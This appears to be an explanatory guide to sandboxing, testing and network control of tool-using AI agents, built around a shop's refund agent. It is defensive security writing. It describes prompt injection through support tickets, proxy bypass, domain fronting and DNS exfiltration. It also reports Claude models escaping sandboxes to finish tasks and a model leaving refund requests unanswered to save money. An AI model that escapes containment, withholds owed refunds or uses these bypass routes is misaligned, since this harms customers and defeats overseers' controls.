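# Testing and sandboxing software agents that call external services

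## How agents use outside services and what can go wrong

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, only produces text. A software agent is a program that acts on that text. The model generates the next step, ordinary code carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, repeating until the task ends. Businesses use agents to write and run code, change bookings, update insurance claims and answer customers. Much of this work relies on external services, which are systems outside the agent's own code that it reaches over a network, such as a payment company, a mail provider or a public registry of software packages. Other organisations run these services and can change them at any time. Many calls to them also have side effects, which are lasting changes such as a payment or a sent email.

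Engineers have two main ways to make such an agent safe to use. They can confine it in a sandbox, an environment that enforces limits on which files, processes and networks the agent's code can reach, and they can test the agent or its parts under controlled conditions to see how it behaves. Both practices are much older than language models, and agents make both more difficult.

### One refund from start to finish

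Take a shop whose agent handles refunds. It has four tools: one reads a support ticket, one looks up an order, one issues a refund through a payment service and one emails the customer. A customer has paid $80 for two items, one at $50 and one at $30. The shop has set three rules:

- refunds never exceed the amount paid;
- the agent refunds each item at most once;
- email goes only to the address on the order.

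The customer writes that the $30 item arrived broken. The harness, which is the ordinary code around the model, sends the model its instructions, a description of each tool and the new task. The model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request that names the ticket-reading tool and the ticket number. Nothing has happened yet, because the model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's guide *How tool use works*. The harness fetches the ticket, adds its text to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The model then asks to look up the order, and the harness runs that too. Next the model requests a $30 refund. The harness sends a message over the internet to the payment service, which moves the money and returns a confirmation. A fourth call sends the email. The model then replies without a tool call, and the loop stops. *Unrolling the Codex agent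 loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where one user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

The model works only from the text that the harness returns. Anthropic notes that Claude receives a tool's description and result, never the code behind it. If the refund tool wrongly reports success, the model sees nothing in the conversation to contradict it, and the customer gets an email confirming a refund that was never made. However, the harness carries out all four of these calls, so a programmer can add a check there before the money is sent. Some tools don't allow such a check. Web search, for instance, can run on the model provider's own servers, and the harness usually receives the results only after the search is finished.

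Of the shop's rules, the payment service enforces only the cap on the total. A shop can issue several refunds against one charge as long as they add up to no more than the original amount, according to *Refund and cancel payments*, a guide from the large payment company Stripe. Stripe's *Create a refund* states that a request for more than the remaining amount produces an error. If the agent refunds the $50 item twice, the second request fails because only $30 of the $80 charge is left. If it refunds the $30 item twice, both requests go through because they total only $60. The service therefore blocks a repeat refund for an item only when it would push the total above the original charge. Wix's *About Preventing Unintended Refunds*, written for developers whose apps issue refunds through Wix's platform, warns that the server rejects a duplicate full refund but processes a duplicate partial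 one. A mail service won't enforce the address rule, because it delivers to whatever address it gets.

### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the security risks of agents into misuse by users, misbehaviour by the model and attacks from outside. An agent that depends on other people's services also faces the risk that those services will fail.

Users can be careless or malicious, and the agent often can't tell which. For example, a customer who has already been refunded $30 for a broken item may open a second ticket about it. The ticket would read the same whether the customer was dishonest or the first email went to spam. Staff are users too, and Anthropic counts asking the agent to bypass a check because it is annoying as misuse.

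The model can also make mistakes that nobody tried to cause. In the refund case, it might mix up the two items and refund $50 for the one that cost $30. Such mistakes are common. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran models on *τ-bench* (2024), a simulated customer-service desk where agents issue refunds and change bookings. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most frequent violation for every model, though the newest models broke far fewer rules overall. Another language model judged the violations, on only 26 tasks, so their ranking is probably more reliable than any exact rate. The $50 refund breaks none of the shop's three rules, because it is under $80, it is the item's first refund, and the email goes to the right place.

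Greater ability may not stop an agent from overreaching. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions, and its engineers have watched Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to finish a task. A model can also pursue its goal by doing too little. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a simulated vending business, run by the testing firm Andon Labs, in which Claude Opus 5 refunded customers a total of $8.54 over six runs. The rival model GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. During one run, Opus 5 concluded that it could save money by leaving refund emails unanswered, since it saw no clear penalty for doing so. A refund agent that pays nobody follows all three of the shop's rules, because they limit what the agent may do but don't require it to issue refunds.

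A service failure can cause harm without anyone's bad intent or bad judgement. For example, the harness sends the $30 refund and the payment service carries it out, but the confirmation gets lost. The harness gets an error and tries again. Wix lists retries after network errors among the causes of duplicate refunds, and in this case the second refund would also go through.

### Prompt injection

Outside attackers can target an agent's servers and network as they would any other program's, but they can also use prompt injection, which is specific to language models. Prompt injection means planting text that steers an agent towards someone else's ends, either in material the agent reads or in a prompt that a user is tricked into pasting. Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence prompt injection* distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker types into the chat, from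 indirect injection, where the instructions are inside web pages, documents, emails or tickets. The refund agent reads tickets every day, and anyone can send one. An attacker might write a plausible complaint and add, further down, that the customer has a new email address and that the full order details should go there. If the model complies, it breaks the address rule and sends the customer's data to the attacker.

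The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can block that by passing the form's contents to the database separately, as data. Language models have no equivalent, because the shop's instructions and the customer's complaint reach the model as one run of text. Codex labels each message with a role that indicates how much weight it should carry, as Bolin explains, but a label only influences the model. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reviews the current defences: software that detects injection attempts, training that gives instructions priority over data, and markers that show the model which text is data. The NCSC argues that all of them try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology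 that does not inherently make one. It prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program with legitimate powers that an outsider can trick into misusing them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the weakness may never go away entirely, so defenders should try to reduce its impact.

On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, Anthropic reports that attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 succeed about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time when the attacker can adapt over a hundred attempts. The higher figure is the one to plan around for a shop with a public support address, since an attacker can easily send a hundred tickets. The low figure also depends on the attack arriving in outside content rather than in the user's instructions. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher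 emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that read like routine work but included a step to copy the machine's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it. Over 25 repetitions, Claude completed the theft 24 times. The instruction came from the user, so there was nothing anomalous for a filter to catch.

### Why ordinary tests do not suffice

Ordinary tests are still useful. The refund tool is conventional code, so a programmer can confirm in milliseconds that it rejects an $81 refund on an $80 order, and can repeat the test at any time with the same result. Testing the model's choice of calls is harder.

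The same ticket can lead to different runs because a model picks each word partly at random. *τ-bench* therefore proposed a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. With c successes in n trials, the estimate for one task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things from a. If the refund agent handles a ticket correctly in 18 of 20 trials, its success rate is 90%, but the estimated chance of five correct runs in a row is 8,568 / 15,504, or about 55%. The more familiar measure pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, would be 100%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can throw away bad drafts, but not a refund desk, which can't throw away a refund it has issued.

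*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds, with 20 attempts at each. The table shows the results for three of the models tested.

| Model | Average success per attempt | Tasks with at least one success in 20 | Tasks with 20 successes in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | – | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | – | 17.6% |
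| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |

Opus 5 succeeded in all 20 attempts on nearly half the tasks. If it had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would do so on only about one in 3,500. Its failures are concentrated in the remaining tasks, where it succeeds around 36% of the time. An average over all tickets would hide this from the shop, which needs to find out which kinds of ticket the agent often fails on.

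Agents can produce different results on the same task even with the randomness turned down. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times with the temperature, the setting that controls random choice, at zero wherever a model allowed it, and outcomes still varied. They point to causes such as rounding differences in the arithmetic and the changing load on the provider's servers. Some models also coped well with technical faults but gave different results when the researchers rephrased the instructions, which matters because customers word the same complaint in many ways.

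Tests against live services can also have side effects. Twenty trials against the live payment service could issue twenty refunds, and sent emails can't be unsent. Each trial needs its own copy of the order records, reset to the same starting point, and Li and colleagues built a test environment that provides this. Their tests also check the state the agent leaves behind instead of relying on its closing message. Every task has a set of checks, each worth 1 or 0, and the score is their product, so one failed check fails the run. For the broken item, the checks would include one $30 refund on the right order and no change to anyone else's order. The scoring is this strict because many failed runs ended cleanly after valid calls that had changed records. On average across the models, about 80% of failures came from agents that did not recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup, and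 sometimes carried on as if the action had worked.

Anthropic points out that a remote tool can change its behaviour after approval, whereas a team can read the code of a locally installed tool and keep it at a fixed version. The change can happen in the middle of a run. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and Bolin notes that an MCP server can alter the list of tools it offers during a conversation. If the payment service began to read amounts in cents, the shop's old tests would still pass because they use a saved reply, but the customer would receive 30 cents. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating evaluations over time for this reason.

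### Containment and testing

Anthropic splits the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Rabanser and colleagues take the same idea from safety engineering and calculate risk as the probability of a violation times the average severity of violations. Containment reduces the potential damage by limiting what the agent can do. Testing estimates the probability of failure, which developers can then try to reduce.

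Suppose tests at a hypothetical shop suggest that one ticket in 200 ends in a wrong refund, with an average loss of $30. The expected loss is 15 cents a ticket, or $1,500 over 10,000 tickets, which the shop may well accept. But this estimate assumes that the agent can refund only the order it is handling. If the agent has a credential that can pay any amount to any account, the error rate may stay at one in 200, but the shop can no longer predict the average loss.

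A sandbox can't prevent errors in the actions it permits. OpenAI (2026) describes how it runs Codex on its own systems, where the sandbox determines where the agent can write, whether it can reach the network and which paths stay protected. Settings like these can't distinguish a correct $30 refund from a mistaken second one, since both go to a permitted service through a permitted tool. The shop could tighten the sandbox until the agent can issue no refunds, but that would defeat the agent's purpose. How much freedom to allow depends on how often the agent errs, which only testing can measure.

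Testing can miss rare failures. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of passing 100 test runs. Tests on a random sample of tickets also don't reproduce the behaviour of attackers, who keep trying until something works. Human approval reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved roughly 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. Its engineers therefore design the boundary first and steer the model's behaviour second. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability score for a similar reason, since an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a good average.

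## Isolating the agent's code, files and tools

A sandbox is easier to choose once the team knows the worst each tool could do. The team can list the tools in a table, with one row per tool, and record whether each tool reads or writes, whether anyone can undo its effect, and the most harmful single call it would accept.

### The tool inventory

| Tool | Reads or writes | Can anyone undo it? | Worst single call |
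|---|---|---|---|
| Read ticket | Reads | Nothing to undo | Brings an attacker's instructions into the conversation |
| Look up order | Reads | Nothing to undo | Gives the model another customer's address and purchases |
| Issue refund | Writes | Only if the customer pays the money back | Refunds the largest order on the shop's account |
| Send email | Writes | No | Sends everything in the conversation to a stranger |

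The last column depends on what the tool accepts, whatever the shop expects the model to send. The broken item cost $30, but if the refund tool accepts any order number and amount, and the shop's largest order was $4,000, the worst single call costs $4,000. A programmer can reduce that loss by giving the model fewer choices. If the harness sets the order number when the ticket arrives, and the tool accepts only an item from that order and looks up the price itself, one call can lose at most $50. The programmer can also enforce the shop's address rule by removing the email tool's address field and having the harness take the address from the order.

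A long inventory should also be ranked by harm, and a team could use the scale from 0 to 10 in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Overwriting a scratch file scores 0 because it is local and fully reversible. Deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

Some risks come from a combination of rows. The programmer Simon Willison uses the name "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. The refund agent has all three, through order lookup, tickets and email. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) suggest splitting such a task into stages with different permissions. In the shop, one stage could read the ticket and return only an item number and a reason from a fixed list, while another issues the refund and sends the email without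 seeing the customer's text. A hijacked first stage couldn't send anyone's address anywhere, but it could still name the wrong item. Wang and Zheng acknowledge a similar limit in their own design.

### Labels that come with a tool

Many tools arrive with labels describing their own risks. Under the MCP standard, the server that offers a tool can attach these labels, and the agent's software can read them before making a call. Model Context Protocol (2026), a review by the standard's maintainers, describes the main ones:

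- read-only means that the tool changes nothing;
- destructive means that its changes may delete or overwrite something, where a non-destructive tool only adds;
- idempotent means that repeating a call with the same arguments is safe.

By default, software that follows the standard cautiously treats an unlabelled tool as one that writes data, may destroy data, and isn't safe to call repeatedly. However, many servers don't label their tools, and client software varies in how strictly it applies these defaults.

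A tool's label can be accurate and still mislead. The maintainers advise marking a tool as non-destructive if it only adds things. A refund adds a payment and an email adds a message, so the refund and email tools could both correctly be marked non-destructive, even though they are the two tools in the shop's inventory whose effects are hard to reverse.

A server's owner can dishonestly label a tool read-only when it deletes files, because the label is only text in the tool's description and no code checks it against what the tool does. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the standard's programming reference, says client software should never base decisions about tool use on labels from untrusted servers. The maintainers add that anyone who needs a guarantee should get it from a sandbox or network controls.

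Labels can still add caution. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always asks for approval before calling a tool labelled destructive, even if it is also labelled read-only. A false read-only label therefore can't cancel that prompt, though a false destructive label can cause an unnecessary one. This rule won't catch a harmful tool that isn't labelled destructive, so the shop should fill in the inventory itself and have the harness enforce it.

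### What the sandbox shares with the host

None of the four tools runs code written by the model, so the harness can check each call against a short list of permitted arguments. Suppose the shop adds a fifth tool that runs short Python scripts, so the agent can open spreadsheets that business customers attach to their tickets. A single call could then do anything the script's user account can do on that machine, such as deleting the order records. Nobody can list every harmful script in advance, so the shop has to restrict the environment where the scripts run.

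The main types of isolation differ in how much they share with the host, the machine they run on. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs use system calls to get files, memory and network connections from the kernel, and a bug in the code that handles those calls can give a program control of the whole machine.

A process sandbox runs the script as an ordinary program on the host, but the kernel blocks its access to certain files and connections. Bubblewrap does this on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. A container gives the script its own file system and its own view of running processes, but still uses the host's kernel. gVisor adds a second kernel to a container, an ordinary program called the Sentry that answers the script's system calls. gVisor's *Security Model* explains that no call passes straight through to the host, and that the Sentry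 may make only a small, fixed set of system calls of its own. A virtual machine (VM) runs a complete operating system, with its own kernel, on simulated hardware.

| Isolation | Shared with the host | Typical start-up | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox (bubblewrap) | Kernel, and any host files the rules permit | 30 ms | Kernel bugs; files the rules forgot |
| Container (Docker) | Kernel | 300 ms | Kernel bugs; any host folder made visible inside |
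| Container with its own kernel (gVisor) | A restricted part of the kernel's functions | 200 ms | Bugs in the Sentry; leaks through shared hardware |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | Hardware, and the program that simulates devices | 100 ms | Bugs in that program or the host code behind it; leaks through shared hardware |

The start-up times are approximations by Wang and Zheng, who benchmarked only Docker and their own process sandbox. The VM starts faster than the container here because it runs on Firecracker, which Amazon's cloud division, AWS, built for short jobs and which leaves out most of what a normal computer has. AWS lists Firecracker's devices as a network card, a disk and a keyboard with one button. The paper *Firecracker* gives a memory overhead below 5 MB and a start-up time under 125 ms; a full desktop VM takes longer to start.

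Start-up time is seldom a good reason to choose weaker isolation, because loading software usually takes much longer than setting up the boundary. In *Readie* (2026), Sivaraman, Li and colleagues started a container that needed three large Python packages, with none of its files already on the machine. It took 17.4 seconds to be ready, and downloading and unpacking the packages took 15.0 of them. The shop can avoid most of that wait by keeping a prepared image with a spreadsheet package on the server. Isolation can also add little delay once the agent is running. In *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on healthcare agents, gVisor added 2 to 5 ms to each new connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 ms to respond.

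Specialists disagree about whether a VM is safer than gVisor. gVisor's documentation warns against assuming that virtualisation hardware makes a system more secure, since the code that simulates devices can also have bugs. *Tracekit Box* (2026) chose Firecracker as the strongest isolation that still starts quickly enough to give every job its own machine. Both projects are defending their own designs. Wang and Zheng, whose product is a process sandbox, have less reason to favour VMs, but they still recommend a small VM where mutually hostile users share a computer.

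Either gVisor or a small VM would be sensible for the spreadsheet tool, because anyone can send the shop a file, and a plain container would leave only the shared kernel between a malicious file and the server. A process sandbox is better suited to a developer's own laptop, where the agent has to work with the files already there. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) found that fewer than 40% of the coding-agent users he surveyed ran a sandbox. He surveyed only 68 people, recruited largely through his own contacts, and treats the result as anecdotal.

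### Files, settings and resource limits

People usually give a container or VM access to files by mounting a folder, which makes the folder visible inside. Strong isolation doesn't help if they mount the wrong folder. The spreadsheet tool needs one read-only folder that holds the current ticket's attachment and one empty folder for results. It doesn't need access to the order database, the harness's code or other customers' attachments.

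Default settings may be looser than people expect. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the manual for the process sandbox in its coding agent Claude Code, explains that by default commands can write only to the current project folder but can read the entire computer apart from certain denied folders. To narrow this access, users can deny reading of the whole home folder and then allow only the project. The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, so configuring the sandbox alone limits only some of the agent's access.

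Two other defaults let commands run without a sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, for instance because a package is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it unless an administrator has set `failIfUnavailable`. Also, when a restriction makes a command fail, Claude may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox, and the user can agree. Administrators can switch this off too. Both defaults make sense for a developer who is watching the screen, but a refund agent runs unattended at night, so it should not be able to run any commands when its sandbox can't start.

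Some files inside a writable folder need protection because other programs act on them later. A script that can't leave its sandbox may still edit a settings file, and the harness may then apply those settings outside the sandbox. Codex therefore keeps the project's `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` subfolders read-only. The `.git` folder can contain scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically. Anthropic's manual warns about write access to shell start-up files and folders of executable programs for the same reason. It also warns against giving the sandbox access to Docker's control socket, which programs use to control Docker, because that effectively gives sandboxed programs control of the host.

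A script can also do damage by using up memory, processor time or disk space. gVisor leaves this to the host, so the operator has to set limits there. On Linux this is usually done with a cgroup, which caps what a group of processes can use. The right cap is hard to find. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded 144 runs of coding tasks and found that the agent program itself needed about 185 MB of memory, while the commands it ran could push the total to between 2 and 4 GB for a second or two. One run averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB. A cap near the average would have killed that run, but raising it to near the peak would have reserved memory that was idle nearly all the time.

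In their setup, the agent ran inside the container, so killing the container also ended the agent's whole conversation. If the harness runs outside the sandbox, a script that exceeds the cap can be killed without ending the conversation, and the model receives an error. The shop can then set a firm limit, say 1 GB and 30 seconds per spreadsheet, and pass the few larger files to staff. It should also limit the number of attempts. Zheng and colleagues found runs of three or more consecutive test commands in at least 85% of tasks, and one agent made 56 attempts in a row.

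### How Anthropic contains three products

In May 2026 Anthropic described how it isolates three products that run the same family of models. The designs differ because the products have different users and run on different machines.

The chat product claude.ai runs code in gVisor containers on Anthropic's servers and deletes the files when the session ends. No code runs on the user's computer, so the main task is to protect Anthropic's own systems and isolate customers from one another. The drawback is that Claude has no lasting workspace and can't reach the user's files. The refund agent's spreadsheet tool can work within the same limits, since it needs each attachment only once.

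Claude Code runs on a developer's own machine and has to work with the developer's files. At launch it could read freely but needed approval to write, run commands or use the network. Within weeks users were paying less attention to the approval prompts, so Anthropic added a process sandbox, in which most commands run without approval.

Cowork does general office work on the user's desktop. Anthropic didn't expect Cowork's users to judge whether a shell command was safe, so it put the work inside a VM. The VM can access nothing on the computer except the folder that the user picks and a settings folder. Folders can be read-only, writable, or writable with deletion forbidden. Anthropic also warns that symbolic links, which are files that point to other locations, can lead out of a permitted folder. To prevent this, the software has to follow a link before it checks whether the path is allowed.

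At first the harness and its agent loop ran inside Cowork's VM too. This was more secure because no program outside the VM could grant an exception. Claude Code has such a program, and a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get it to run a command unsandboxed. But whenever Cowork's VM failed to start, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic moved the loop outside and left code execution inside, so that Claude could still answer the user and help find the fault. Anthropic judges the loss of security to be minimal, since the VM still controls which files and network the code can reach. That holds only as long as the loop cannot run commands on the host.

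Anthropic also moved locally installed MCP servers out of the VM because they were hard to audit there, VM updates broke them, and some needed to communicate with other programs on the computer. The VM no longer confines these servers, and Anthropic treats them like any other software a user installs. Since an agent that runs in a VM may use tools that run outside it, buyers may want to ask which tools run inside.

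When a developer opened a project, Claude Code used to read the project's settings before the developer had confirmed that they trusted the folder. Those settings can define a hook, which is a command that runs automatically at a certain moment. An attacker could put a hook in a public project, and when someone downloaded and opened the project for review, the command would run before the trust prompt appeared. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three vulnerabilities in which code ran before the user had agreed to anything. Anthropic fixed each one by making Claude Code wait until the user had accepted the folder before reading the project's settings. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its settings like a request from the internet.

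Isolation also caused trouble for the companies that bought Cowork. Many use software to monitor staff computers for signs of an attack, but Cowork's VM appears to that software as a single program, and its isolation hides the activity inside. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A company that adopts a VM should agree with its security staff beforehand which events the harness will record outside the VM.

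Across the three products, the failures were in Anthropic's own additions rather than in the established isolation software. The most serious was in a custom network filter. This is a strong argument for a small team to configure gVisor or an existing VM product and write as little of its own isolation code as possible.

### Human approval and technical limits

Anthropic has published three percentages that are easy to confuse. They measure different things, and none is the share of harm prevented.

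Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, a rate that had risen to 97% by August 2026. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. When Claude presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected 39% of the plans. They may often have done so for reasons of taste, but the figure suggests that people pay attention when they have something substantial to judge.

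Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. The figure counts interruptions, so it would have been just as high if the sandbox had allowed something dangerous without asking.

The 83% figure is for auto mode, in which another language model reviews Claude Code's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* tested this reviewer on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't give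 permission to overwrite the project's history.

The automated reviewer misses one overeager action in six, but it did much better than people in an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task during which one prompt was replaced with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than an employee would, so people may do better at work. Anthropic also has a product to promote. Still, the decline over a session fits what one would expect from fatigue, and it is a strong argument against any design that relies on people to check carefully after dozens of prompts.

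Evidence from real use also favors auto mode, but it is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm (7 or more on Anthropic's scale) that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so some of the gap may come from differences in the work they were doing.

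Where a technical limit fits, it is a better choice than human review, because reviewers tire. The shop shouldn't ask staff to confirm the address on each email when the harness can fill it in. An automated reviewer is useful for actions too varied for a fixed rule, but it is a model and sometimes makes mistakes, so it belongs inside a sandbox. It also needs to fail safely. If Codex's automatic reviewer crashes or times out, the action doesn't go ahead.

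Technical limits can't settle some decisions, such as whether the photo on a ticket shows the $30 item or the $50 one. If a mistake would be expensive or irreversible, a person should decide. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, and says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

Approval works best when requests are rare and the person has enough information to disagree. If the shop handled 10,000 tickets and asked about every refund and every email, staff would get 20,000 prompts and soon stop reading them. If it asked only about refunds over $200 and repeat claims on the same order, and these made up 2% of tickets, staff would have 200 decisions to make. Each request should show the ticket, the order and any earlier refunds, because staff would have no reason to reject one that showed only "issue_refund,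 item 2, $30". The harness has to hold the call until the person answers and then send exactly what they approved, so that the agent can't change the amount after approval.

### What a reviewer should see

A reviewer, whether a colleague or an outside auditor, should ask for evidence from the running system, because a design document may describe a sandbox that someone later switched off. For the refund agent, that evidence would include:

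- an inventory that matches the list of tools the harness actually sends to the model, with each worst call worked out from the arguments the tool accepts;
- the name of whoever filled in the read-only, destructive and idempotent entries, and confirmation that the harness doesn't take them from an outside server;
- the isolation in force for each tool, including any tool that runs outside the sandbox and who accepted that;
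- every mounted folder with its mode, and proof that the agent can't edit the harness's settings;
- the limits on memory, time, processes and attempts, with a record of what happened when a script hit one;
- a demonstration that the script tool stops working when its sandbox can't start;
- the number of approvals each member of staff handles in a day, the share they reject, and how many deliberately wrong refunds they caught when a manager slipped some into the queue;
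- a log of the agent's actions, stored outside the sandbox, that the security staff have opened and can read.

An unexplained gap in the tool inventory is reason enough to withhold approval, because nobody can say what the worst call to an unlisted tool would do. A high rate of staff approvals is not reason enough by itself, but if staff also approve most of the planted refunds, the shop should treat the refunds they approve as unreviewed and lower the amount the agent can pay out.

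## Restricting network destinations and credentials

A script in a well-built sandbox can't read the host's files, but if the network is open, it can still send out any data it has. Engineers usually control this outbound traffic, called egress, with an allow-list of the only permitted destinations and a proxy, a program that every outbound request must pass through.

Limits on network destinations and credentials shouldn't depend on anyone's intent. In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, Claude followed a prompt pasted by an employee and sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same, and concludes that only the environment could have stopped the theft, through a network rule that blocks the upload and a file rule that keeps the credentials out of reach. The exercise covered one prompt and one employee,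 so its results don't establish a general success rate for such attacks. But an allow-list that excluded the destination address would have blocked all 24 uploads.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose the shop's harness runs in a container and sends the $30 refund to a payment service at `payments.example`. The container must first turn that name into a numeric address, normally by asking a DNS server. The DNS server receives only the name, and it can refuse to answer for names outside a list. McCanna recommends this restriction in *Inspecting Claude Code’s Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying*. Lookups need their own limit because they can carry data out. Whoever owns a domain receives the lookups for names under it, so a hijacked script could send a customer's street address to an attacker by looking up `4-elm-street.attacker.example`, without opening a connection.

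After looking up a host name, the container sends packets to its numeric address. A firewall can filter these packets by address, port number and protocol. It normally has no access to the host name, and it can't distinguish a refund from a request for the full customer list. One address may also serve many websites. INNOQ's *I sandboxed my coding agents. Now I control their network* describes abandoning the approval of individual addresses because there was no way to tell which domains they belonged to.

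A proxy can filter connections by host name. To reach an encrypted site through a proxy, a program first sends an unencrypted message with the host name and port, and the proxy either refuses or opens the connection. If it opens the connection, it then relays data it can't read, so it can't verify that the program is using the site it named. Anthropic warns that its default sandbox proxy relies on the host name the program supplies, which makes domain fronting possible. In domain fronting, a program gives the proxy a permitted name and then, inside the encrypted connection, requests a different site hosted on the same network.

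TLS, the encryption behind every `https` address, hides the rest of the request, including the method (GET to read, POST to submit), path, headers and body. To read these, a proxy must decrypt the traffic using a certificate that the container trusts, then open a second encrypted connection to the payment service. The shop can then write a rule that permits POST requests to `/refunds` and nothing else at that host.

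### Leaving only one way out

Most programs find their proxy through environment variables, settings such as `HTTPS_PROXY` that a program reads when it starts. But programs can ignore these settings. *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, by the developer simedw, gives a few lines of Python that do so and connect directly. An agent that writes code could do the same unintentionally by choosing a library that doesn't read the settings.

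In a second attempt, simedw put the container on a Docker network whose only link to the internet was the proxy. This left several gaps. Docker's own DNS service still answered lookups, the container could reach other ports on the proxy and services on the host, and firewall rules written for IPv4 had no effect on IPv6 traffic. In the final version, a firewall allows traffic only to the proxy's address and port and drops everything else, including DNS. The proxy does the lookups instead. The environment variables remain only so that ordinary programs can find the proxy.

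The agent also mustn't be able to change the firewall. INNOQ's developer keeps the rules inside the VM and warns that only root, the administrator account, should be able to edit them, or the agent could open the network itself. According to Depot's *Use egress filters for GitHub Actions runners*, any process with root access can modify its filter. Keeping the rules outside the sandbox avoids this problem. Docker's *AI governance* describes that arrangement, and the sandbox in Claude Code connects to the internet only through a proxy that Anthropic runs outside it. GitHub (2026) announced a similar plan in March for the machines that run its customers' automated builds, with a firewall outside each VM that would stay in force even if an attacker gained root access inside.

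A firewall can also fail to load. The INNOQ rules disappeared whenever the VM restarted, so the developer added a service that reloads them and a warning that flashes if the reload fails. Cutting off the network on failure is safer, but it locked the developer out of the VM. The refund agent should not start without both its sandbox and its firewall.

Some traffic may not pass through an agent's firewall. The firewall in Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's coding agent, covers only processes that the agent starts through its shell tool. GitHub says it does not cover MCP servers or setup steps, warns that sophisticated attacks may get past it, and advises against treating it as a complete defence. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex's local rules do not cover MCP servers or app connectors either.

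### Building the allow-list

A team can build the list in six steps:

1. Deny all outbound traffic.
2. Run the agent on typical tasks under supervision and record every destination it tries to reach.
3. List the destinations it needs, with a reason for each.
4. Narrow each entry by host, path and method.
5. Block private addresses, even for names on the list.
6. Turn on enforcement and log every decision.

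During the supervised run, the team can either let traffic through or keep blocking it. GitHub's planned firewall has a monitoring mode that lets requests out and records each one with the command that made it. INNOQ's developer blocks everything and adds domains after reading the log of refusals. Monitoring is quicker, because a blocked agent may stop at the first refusal and never reach the later destinations. But monitoring also lets a hijacked agent send data out, so the shop should use it only with invented orders and test credentials.

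The list of allowed destinations may be short. INNOQ's developer needed 12 entries for daily programming work and has rarely changed them. An agent may also contact addresses it doesn't need. Claude Code requests configuration from two addresses when it starts, and simedw's proxy immediately answers both with "not found" because Claude Code hung when a reply had an unexpected form.

The same domain pattern can permit different hosts in different products, so teams should check what it means in theirs. In Codex and Docker's hosted platform, `example.com` permits only that host, while in GitHub's firewall it also permits every subdomain. `*.example.com` excludes `example.com` itself in both Codex and Docker. In Docker it also covers only one level of subdomain, according to *Network policies*, so it matches `api.example.com` but not `v2.api.example.com`. A team that copies its list from one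 product to another could allow or block hosts by accident.

Restricting an agent's HTTP methods can protect a service from unwanted changes. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting that permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the methods programs normally use to read. The setting does little to stop an agent from sending data to a hostile site, since a GET request can carry a customer's details in the web address.

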